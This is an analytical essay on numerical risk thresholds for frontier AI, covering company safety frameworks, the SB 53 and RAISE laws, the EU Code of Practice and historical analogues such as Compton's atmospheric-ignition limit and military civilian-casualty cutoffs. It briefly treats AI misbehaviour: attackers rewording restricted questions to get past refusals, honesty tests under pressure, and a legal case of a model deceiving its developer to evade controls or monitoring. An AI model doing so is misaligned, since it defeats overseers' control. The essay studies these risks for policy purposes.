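Three of the four companies have attached figures to particular tests.

| Company | Test | Figure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
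| xAI (until June 2026) | Restricted questions on biology and chemistry | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 | Condition for release |
| xAI (until June 2026) | MASK, a test of honesty under pressure | Dishonest less than 1 time in 2 | Condition for release |
| Magic | LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems | More than 50% correct | Magic must have tests for dangerous abilities ready, or halt development |
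| Meta | Simple hacking challenges | 75% solved within ten attempts | Harder tests before release |
| Meta | BioTIER, on biological weapons | At least 80% refused or answered safely, and 40% under attack | Example of a condition for release |

xAI (2025) wrote the restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It gave no reason for choosing 1 in 20, or for choosing 1 in 2 on MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed.

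The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the two limits "near-meaningless". It also quotes xAI as saying that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. The MASK limit made no exception for a model's intended use.

In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped both figures without explaining why or replacing them. It now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin. This is closer in form to a risk threshold than the old limits were. But xAI doesn't say what probability it would accept, so outsiders have less to check than before.

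This was not xAI's first deletion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a draft of the policy contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Publishing a number, even a poor one, helps people notice if it is later removed.

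Magic's 50% threshold triggers more work but is not a condition for release. METR groups Magic with companies that had not yet released frontier models and planned intensive testing only once their models neared the frontier. The threshold therefore seems to mark how close a model is to the best coding models, not how dangerous it is. It soon became outdated. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) reported that a mid-sized model scored 87.7% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, though Magic may have had an earlier version in mind.

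Meta's hacking figure is also a trigger, and a fairly sensitive one. A model that solves a challenge on 13% of its attempts has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. That sensitivity is reasonable because a false alarm leads only to some further testing by Meta.

The BioTIER figures matter more because they are relevant to decisions about releasing a model. A model could meet them while giving unsafe answers to one in five dangerous requests, and to three in five when the user attacks its safeguards. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models, but it doesn't explain how it chose them.

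### From one answer in 20 to deaths per year

To estimate yearly harm from a rate of 1 in 20, an engineer would also need to know the number of attackers, their persistence and skill, their chance of success and the damage they would do. The same is true of OpenAI's refusal rate for Astra.

If a model answers just under 1 in 20 restricted questions, an attacker who needs answers to ten of them and asks each once has almost no chance of getting all ten (about 10⁻¹³). An attacker who rewords each question 50 times has a 92% chance of getting any particular answer and a 45% chance of getting all ten. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, but a jailbreak that works on one question may work on the rest. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI never said whether it measured the answer rate with or without jailbreaks.

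The next table assumes that every attacker is persistent. All the inputs are invented.

| | Few, unskilled attackers | Many, skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of getting all ten answers | 45% | 45% |
| Extra chance of a successful attack with those answers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10 | 1,000 |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
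| Extra expected deaths per year | 0.0009 | 90 |

The same test score is consistent with one extra attack in about 11,000 years or one in 11 years, and the expected deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. The attacks in the right-hand column would happen 450 times as often as HSE's limit allows for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The attacks in the left-hand column would kill too few people for that limit to apply.

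Lowering the answer rate would reduce the harm in both columns, so the score is still useful. But a company can't tell from the score alone whether the remaining harm is tolerable. Some researchers are building models to estimate the missing quantities.

### The case for marginal risk

The table counts only attacks that would not have happened without the model. Similarly, companies that judge a model by its marginal risk count only the risk it adds compared with what is already available, including other companies' models.

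If anyone can find a fact about a virus with a search engine, a model that refuses to state it prevents no attacks and is less useful to students and doctors. In its 2025 policy, xAI allowed its models to answer restricted requests when the information was already easy to find. METR quotes a similar rule from Amazon, which counts only the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools.

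The argument also applies to rival models. OpenAI uses it to justify its competitor clause, and Google DeepMind uses it to argue that a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards.

The argument is sound only if the alternative is as capable and as easy to get as the company's own model, and is likely to remain available. A downloadable model meets the last condition because nobody can recall the copies. But a rival could improve the filters on its online service, and the company that relaxed its own safeguards would then be the easiest route for attackers.

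It also fails for misaligned models, because their risks add up. Google DeepMind seems to accept this, since it lists other public models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse but not safeguards against misalignment.

Even for misuse, a marginal test can give the wrong answer when two companies apply it at once. Suppose each has released an equally dangerous model. Withdrawing only one would change nothing, since attackers would switch to the other, so each model's marginal risk is zero even though withdrawing both would remove the danger.

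### A baseline that moves up

The more familiar objection is that each release raises the baseline, so many small additions can make a large total. In this invented series, the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1.0% without AI. Each company may add at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk from the models already on the market.

| Release | Yearly chance of an attack afterwards | Added to existing models' risk | Added to a world without AI |
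|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Second | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Third | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Fourth | 1.7% | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Fifth | 1.9% | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |

All five releases pass, and the chance of an attack almost doubles. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

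The usual remedy is to keep the baseline constant. If the rule were that no release may leave the chance more than 0.5 points above what it would be without AI, the fourth model would fail. Google DeepMind measures uplift against "a baseline without generative AI", and OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Meta's policy covers a catastrophe only if nobody could currently cause it, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.

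These baselines differ slightly. Google DeepMind's excludes generative AI, but other things can still change, such as the price of laboratory equipment. OpenAI's uses the tools of a particular year. Both will become harder to measure as AI spreads, because a fair test needs a control group that works without AI, and fewer people will be used to doing so.

A fixed baseline also helps only if the company still uses it when deciding on release. Google DeepMind uses one to decide whether a model has reached a critical level for misuse, but may then consider rivals' models when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The fourth model in the table could therefore reach the critical level and still be released because the third was nearly as dangerous. Anthropic's policy also allows marginal risk to influence its decisions.

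A fixed baseline for release would stop a careful newcomer from releasing even a model that added no risk once other companies had used up the 0.5 points, although withholding that model would prevent no attacks. No single company can solve this problem, because the total depends on all of them. Someone would have to limit the combined risk and divide the allowance among developers, and HSE gave up on a similar calculation for nuclear reactors.

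### Twelve policies scored on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave each policy a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

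| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The second column covers risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining it, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

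One criterion let a company describe its risk tolerance in words, for example as a scenario, as long as it did so clearly for each kind of risk. The low scores therefore reflect more than a reluctance to publish probabilities. Setting numerical limits did not guarantee a good score either. xAI set them for test results and scored the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind on risk analysis.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would get 54% overall and 75% for governance, but only 39% for risk analysis. They suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, better drafting could fix many of these policies' faults, but not the weakness in risk analysis, which is what a risk threshold most depends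 on.

The scores are based on companies' written policies and don't measure how safely the companies behave. xAI, for instance, promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The researchers also checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. The scoring relied on their own judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third.

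Several companies, including Meta, xAI and Anthropic, have changed their policies since the assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their wider safety practices as well as their policies, moved Meta from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and got a failing grade.

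## Laws that define catastrophe by deaths and dollars

California and New York laws give numerical definitions to terms that most companies left vague. Both states define a catastrophe as a single incident in which an AI model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Legislators changed these thresholds several times before they became law.

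| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, March 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Governor vetoed a later version in 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Amended |
| California SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Amended |
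| California SB 53, final | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, final | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Where the numbers came from

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the first bill targeted models that could help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered models that could do $500 million of damage, either through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by acting alone in ways that would be criminal for a person.

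The committee's discussion of this definition contains no calculation behind the $500 million. It does record an objection from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill but called the figure "remarkably high" and said it would be extremely hard to assess in early tests. The institute wanted to remove the figure and have developers address the dangerous ability itself. This is a good objection. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a copy of a power company's network, but the same attack on a real network could cause $50 million or $5 billion in damage, depending on the weather, how long the power stays off and who needs it.

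Most opponents made arguments that did not depend on the bill's $500 million figure. Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, said the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction". OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and many critics feared the bill would harm models that anyone can download and modify. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even for harmless uses, and lacked an empirical basis.

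Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had criticised SB 1047. The group recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, partly reflects this advice by excluding harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

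By July 2025, SB 53 used the figures of 100 people and $1 billion, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's legislature had just passed the same figures in its RAISE Act. One bill probably borrowed from the other, since two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen both numbers independently. Industrial regulators similarly copied the one-in-a-million figure from each other.

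By September, the threshold had dropped from 100 people to 50. The committee's analysis that month lists 13 ways Wiener had narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, but it does not list or explain this change. Halving the number widened the definition, so it may have been a concession to the bill's supporters. The industry objections that the committee printed concerned the exemption for smaller developers, whistleblower protections, trade secrets and the size of the fines, and did not mention the 50-person or $1 billion thresholds.

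Another change in wording may matter as much as the number. The July text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final text covers only harm from a single incident. If criminals used a model to attack ten hospitals over a year and 15 patients died in each attack, the 150 deaths could count together as one scheme under the July text. Under the final text, only 15 deaths would count at a time if each attack were a separate incident.

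If legislators considered harm at the casualty limit as bad as harm at the dollar limit, SB 53's July text implied a value of $10 million per casualty and the final text implies $20 million. The second figure is roughly the $5 million per death that the American reactor committee proposed in 1980, adjusted for inflation. This looks like a coincidence, especially as SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death.

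New York's number changed during negotiations between Governor Kathy Hochul and the RAISE Act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The two then agreed on a version that took much of its wording from California. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

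Industry pressure therefore led New York to adopt a stricter number. The definition also became broader, because the model now need only "materially contribute" to the harm. The earlier text required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Companies could accept this change more easily because the penalties had shrunk. The legislature had set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the new maximums as $1 million and $3 million.

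### What crossing the number triggers

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have barred a developer from putting a model into commercial use while there was still an "unreasonable risk" that someone could use its dangerous abilities to cause critical harm. If harm had occurred or was imminent, the state's attorney general could have asked a court to order a full shutdown. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

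SB 53 relies on disclosure and has no such ban. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

| What a large developer must do | When |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework that includes its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and follow it | Review it every year, and justify material changes within 30 days |
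| Publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments for a new model | By the time of release |
| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The 50-person threshold therefore determines which risks a company must write about and, after a disaster, whether the harm alone makes the incident reportable. If a company concluded that its model had a one in ten chance each year of contributing to 50 deaths or more, it would have to publish a summary of that assessment. It could then release the model, unless its own framework prohibited the release. A company that breaks its framework, fails to file a report or makes misleading statements faces a fine of up to $1 million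 per violation.

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that without it companies would have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete. The act took effect in January 2026, and in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 allowed this because it holds a company to its current framework, which the company may change if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did.

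Many near misses also fall outside the law. In the July 2025 text, any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was a critical safety incident, but in the final text it counts only if someone dies or is injured. If an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, it would count only if the model deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

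None of these laws sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. California and New York define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" but give no frequency at which a risk becomes material. A company could call a model's one in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to such a disaster immaterial, and a court could call a one in 10 million chance material, without either contradicting a number in the law. HSE, by contrast, attached a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year to its figure of 50 deaths.

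### The EU Code of Practice

By default, the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, as posing "systemic risk". It does not define that risk by a number of deaths or a sum of money. Companies that make such models can show they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires each company to set its own limits and justify them.

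The company first identifies the systemic risks that its model could create. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It may express these estimates in words instead of numbers.

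Next, the company defines risk tiers. These must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must justify why this method keeps the risks acceptable, and include a safety margin for test errors and possible safeguard failures. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has reduced that risk.

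For biological weapons, for example, a company might set one tier for a model that can explain a textbook, a second for one that can guide a student through a known procedure, and a third for one that can replace an expert. If its model is at the second tier, the company must say which safeguards make that acceptable and why they are sufficient. It must also decide how close the model may come to the third tier before it needs more safeguards.

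SB 53 also requires thresholds, but it does not require a company to show that they are strict enough. The Code does, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk. One company could therefore justify its thresholds by expected deaths and another by the quality of its safeguards, and the two might accept very different risks.

The company sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the criteria look weak, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. It can ask the company to comply with the Act or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation raises serious concern, it can also ask the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

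These powers are much stronger than California's, but it is unclear how the Commission would use them against a company that sets a weak limit. The Code is formally voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, so a company may comply another way. If a company signs, there is no official number for it to exceed, so officials who think it accepts too much risk have to argue that its justification is inadequate.

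### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to LawAI, it has indicated that it will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the Code, and that they can count on "increased trust". Its guidance also treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents that companies must report, so a company might have to report a theft of model weights in Europe but not in California.

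It is too early to tell whether California's or New York's definition of catastrophe affects what companies release. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November, when *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argued that the state's choices would affect AI governance elsewhere. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the companies. New York's act takes effect the same month, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules.

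### Proposals to move the decision to government

Congress may replace the state laws before then or soon after. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This could also remove the state laws' thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, unless Congress adopted them.

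Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", with compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups also want states to remain free to go further than federal law. Anthropic takes a position between the two in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It supports overriding state laws only on the specific safety functions that a federal law covers.

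In the essay announcing Anthropic's pause on 30 November, Amodei outlined federal legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and give the government power over the pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

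The waiting period is a number an inspector could check, but it limits time rather than harm. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" but never zero, without saying how small they should be. The outline would still prevent a company from starting a risky training run on its own judgement alone.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, would give government a larger role in defining the danger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to create a common scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners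 would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

The proposal bases its scale on two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Both systems match safeguards to the danger of what a facility contains, rather than starting from an acceptable number of deaths per year. An AI version would therefore be a set of government capability thresholds rather than a risk threshold. It would also be harder to apply, because an inspector can weigh plutonium, but tests of an AI model may miss abilities that a user later discovers.

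*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, by Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), proposes improving estimates of harm from AI disasters through an exercise like the one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Every year, the Treasury gives insurers a detailed terrorism scenario and asks what it would cost them. One modelled attack on nuclear plants came to more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, according to the paper. A similar exercise for AI would help legislators judge whether $1 billion is a sensible threshold. But insurers would be asked to assume that the scenario happens, so their estimates would not show how likely it is.

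### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's outline was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The plan may do better in the new Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders have backed calls for AI legislation, though the White House may resist.

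The charge has some basis. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably. Audits and resident evaluators take a smaller share of a large company's income than of a small one's. If every developer has to wait the same 90 days, the leader also keeps its lead.

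But the laws that Anthropic has supported so far don't fit the charge that it backs regulation to protect its lead well. SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties, and trade groups complained that it was too lenient on small companies with powerful models. The September letter is also evidence against the charge. One signatory was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation released *The MisAnthropic Statement* two months later. Anthropic's critics are unlikely to want binding federal standards just to protect the company's lead.

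Regulatory capture could still happen later, when someone has to turn words such as "risky" into test results and deadlines. The companies know most about their models, so an agency with few experts would probably rely on their figures. The unsigned framework offers some protection by giving that work to national laboratories and security agencies. The companies have not managed to agree on a scale in three years, and the framework would give the laboratories and agencies six months to produce one.

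## Numbers chosen in wartime and the argument from an AI arms race

California's legislators took months to decide whether a catastrophe starts at 100 casualties or 50. In war, a few officials have chosen comparable numbers in secret, sometimes within hours. One was a limit on the risk that the first atomic bomb would destroy the world, though this limit may never have been used. Another is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must ask a superior to approve an airstrike. Both are relevant to the claim that American AI developers are justified in accepting more risk because they are in a race with China.

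### Three in a million

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to work on the theory of atomic weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what a bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the heat of the bomb started these reactions, and they released enough energy to start more, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, according to the physicist Hans Bethe in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

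The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote after interviewing Compton in 1959. By her account, Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Buck reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan misstates the figure as one in three million, which makes the limit nine times stricter. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), a blog post, points out the same error in a newspaper.

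Compton's limit looks strict as a risk to one person but very lenient as a risk to humanity. For any one person, a risk of three in a million equals three years at the level British regulators call broadly acceptable. But about 2.3 billion people were alive, so the limit allowed almost 7,000 expected deaths, all from a single event that would kill everyone. If the F-N line based on Canvey Island continued to 2.3 billion deaths, it would allow a frequency of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. Compton's limit for one test was about 70,000 times higher. The steeper Dutch line would allow about 2 × 10⁻²² a year, though nobody drew either line with the end of the world in mind.

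### What the physicists calculated

Bethe worked on the problem at once and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later made more detailed calculations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report.

The three physicists compared how fast hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse with how fast it loses energy when electrons give off radiation that escapes through the surrounding air. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where they lacked data, the physicists chose the assumption that made the fire most likely to spread. For example, they assumed that sufficiently energetic nuclei reacted whenever they met.

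Even so, the energy losses were larger at every temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of 1.6, at over 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which no bomb then under consideration could do. In a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy to light through Compton scattering.

The factor of 1.6 is a safety margin, like the spare strength in a bridge, not a probability. The figure of three in a million doesn't follow from the calculation, and to get any probability, someone would also have had to estimate the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

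That chance was not negligible. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord argues that the 1942 group should have required the chance of a major error to be below 1%, and doubts that they could have been so sure. Suppose the chance of a major error was 1%, and the air had a one in 1,000 chance of igniting if there was such an error. The total risk would be ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit, even if ignition was impossible according to the calculation.

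### Did anyone apply the limit?

Bethe denied this. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. During the test, Bethe worried only that the bomb might fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire.

If Bethe was right, the physicists went ahead because they thought the disaster impossible, and never compared a probability with a limit. The number seems to rest on Buck's article alone, written 17 years after the discussion. Bethe may also have grown more dismissive of the concern over time. In 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense", but in a public article in March 1946 he had called the concern "very well taken" (Bethe, 1946). Most likely, Compton took the danger seriously and asked for calculations,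 and the number came later.

Compton's ranking of the outcomes matters more than the number. He recalled thinking it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, so he did not think a race with Germany justified every risk. According to Nautilus, however, he and Oppenheimer pressed ahead while they checked because they feared a German bomb.

Ord gives the group credit for checking but objects to how they did it. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the scientists had reason to want a reassuring answer because the bomb would help their country. A handful of people in one nation also decided for everyone else that the checking was good enough. Ord suggests a second team could have worked on the problem independently, and a "red team" could have made the strongest case against proceeding.

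### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety, asked every company building a superintelligent AI to rigorously calculate the probability that people lose control of it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the calculation Compton was said to have made. Tegmark says it isn't enough for companies to feel good about the risk. He thinks that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for a global safety regime.

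The proposal has an advantage over words such as "low" and "very low" because outsiders could see when the estimate rose. Having several companies make the estimate is a little like Ord's second team, though companies with the same methods and commercial interests could make the same errors.

A Compton constant is only an estimate, so someone would still have to decide how high it may be. Tegmark's proposal also leaves the calculation to insiders, as in 1942. The physics then was much easier than predicting what an AI system will do. Because Konopinski and his colleagues knew which forces were involved, they could exaggerate every danger and still find that energy losses exceeded gains. Nobody has an equivalent equation for whether an AI system will escape control, so a company's percentage would mostly express its staff's judgement.

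### How many civilians a strike may kill

American officers estimate how many civilians a planned airstrike will kill. For years they compared the estimate with a "non-combatant cutoff value", which BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* defines as the number of civilian casualties an operation may cause without approval from senior leaders. If the value was 10, a local commander could approve a strike expected to kill eight civilians but had to ask a higher headquarters about one expected to kill 12. The Israeli military uses a similar system, with levels of 0, 5, 10 and 20.

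| Force and period | Expected civilian deaths in one strike that did not need special approval |
|---|---|
| United States, Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets |
| United States, Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 |
| United States, Iraq and Syria, before late 2015 | Usually 0 |
| United States, Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | Up to 10 or more in some areas |
| Israel, Gaza, before October 2023 | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more |
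| Israel, Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | 20 |
| Israel, Gaza, from 5 November 2023 | 10 for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |

Most of the American figures come from anonymous officials quoted in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). In late 2015 the Pentagon gave more authority over strikes that risked civilian casualties to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war against Islamic State. Until then, Central Command had decided the riskier cases, and some targets had escaped while officers waited for its decision. The riskiest missions still needed White House approval. A limit on civilian casualties could apply to a single city block for a few hours.

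A retired officer told Military Times that the limit depended on the target's importance and on how the local population felt about foreign troops. A 2017 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times said the limit varied by region "for political reasons". By then it was zero in Afghanistan, because civilian deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government.

The American public saw little of this. In 2013 President Obama promised that the US would strike terrorists only with "near-certainty" that the strike would harm no civilians. The White House later said that this standard did not apply to the bombing in Iraq and Syria, PBS reported. A court declaration by Manes (2010) records that in 2010 the Pentagon released briefing slides on damage estimates and strike approvals to lawyers suing for information. In 2018 the Pentagon removed the numerical cutoff from its doctrine, a change that attracted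 little attention, according to Defense Daily.

### Israel's numbers after 7 October

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, killing up to 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leadership changed its limit, letting mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials. Under the order, the military could now also attack low-ranking fighters at home among their families. A senior officer said the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

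+972 Magazine had already reported that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative marked by Lavender, a system for identifying suspected militants (article reproduced in the AI Incident Database). The army replied that it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, according to Fortune (2024).

On the evening of 8 October, the Israeli leadership added a limit for the whole campaign of 500 civilians endangered per day, enough for 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. Officials described this as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US military academy at West Point, told Kingsley that officers might read it as a quota. British companies have similarly treated HSE's upper limits as targets. The leadership removed the daily limit after two days, leaving only the limit on each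 strike.

It tightened the rules on 5 November amid international criticism, and had tightened them again by late January, when nearly all strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians needed special permission. Kingsley found that the rules were still far looser than before the war.

### Approval levels or permitted deaths

Military lawyers can defend these numbers as approval levels, which determine who decides on a strike and do not license any deaths. The laws of war require officers to judge every strike separately, take feasible precautions, and ensure that the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A strike expected to kill three civilians may therefore be unlawful if the target is trivial. A strike above the number can still go ahead with approval, and Israeli commanders occasionally approved strikes on senior Hamas leaders that they knew would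 endanger more than 100 people.

This defence describes the rules correctly but understates the number's effect. Raising it from 0 to 20 means that senior officers no longer review most of the strikes that once needed their approval. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the conflict monitor's own count of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. The higher limit may not explain all of the increase, because Israel was also bombing far more targets. The military says it followed the law, and that Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians affected which precautions were feasible.

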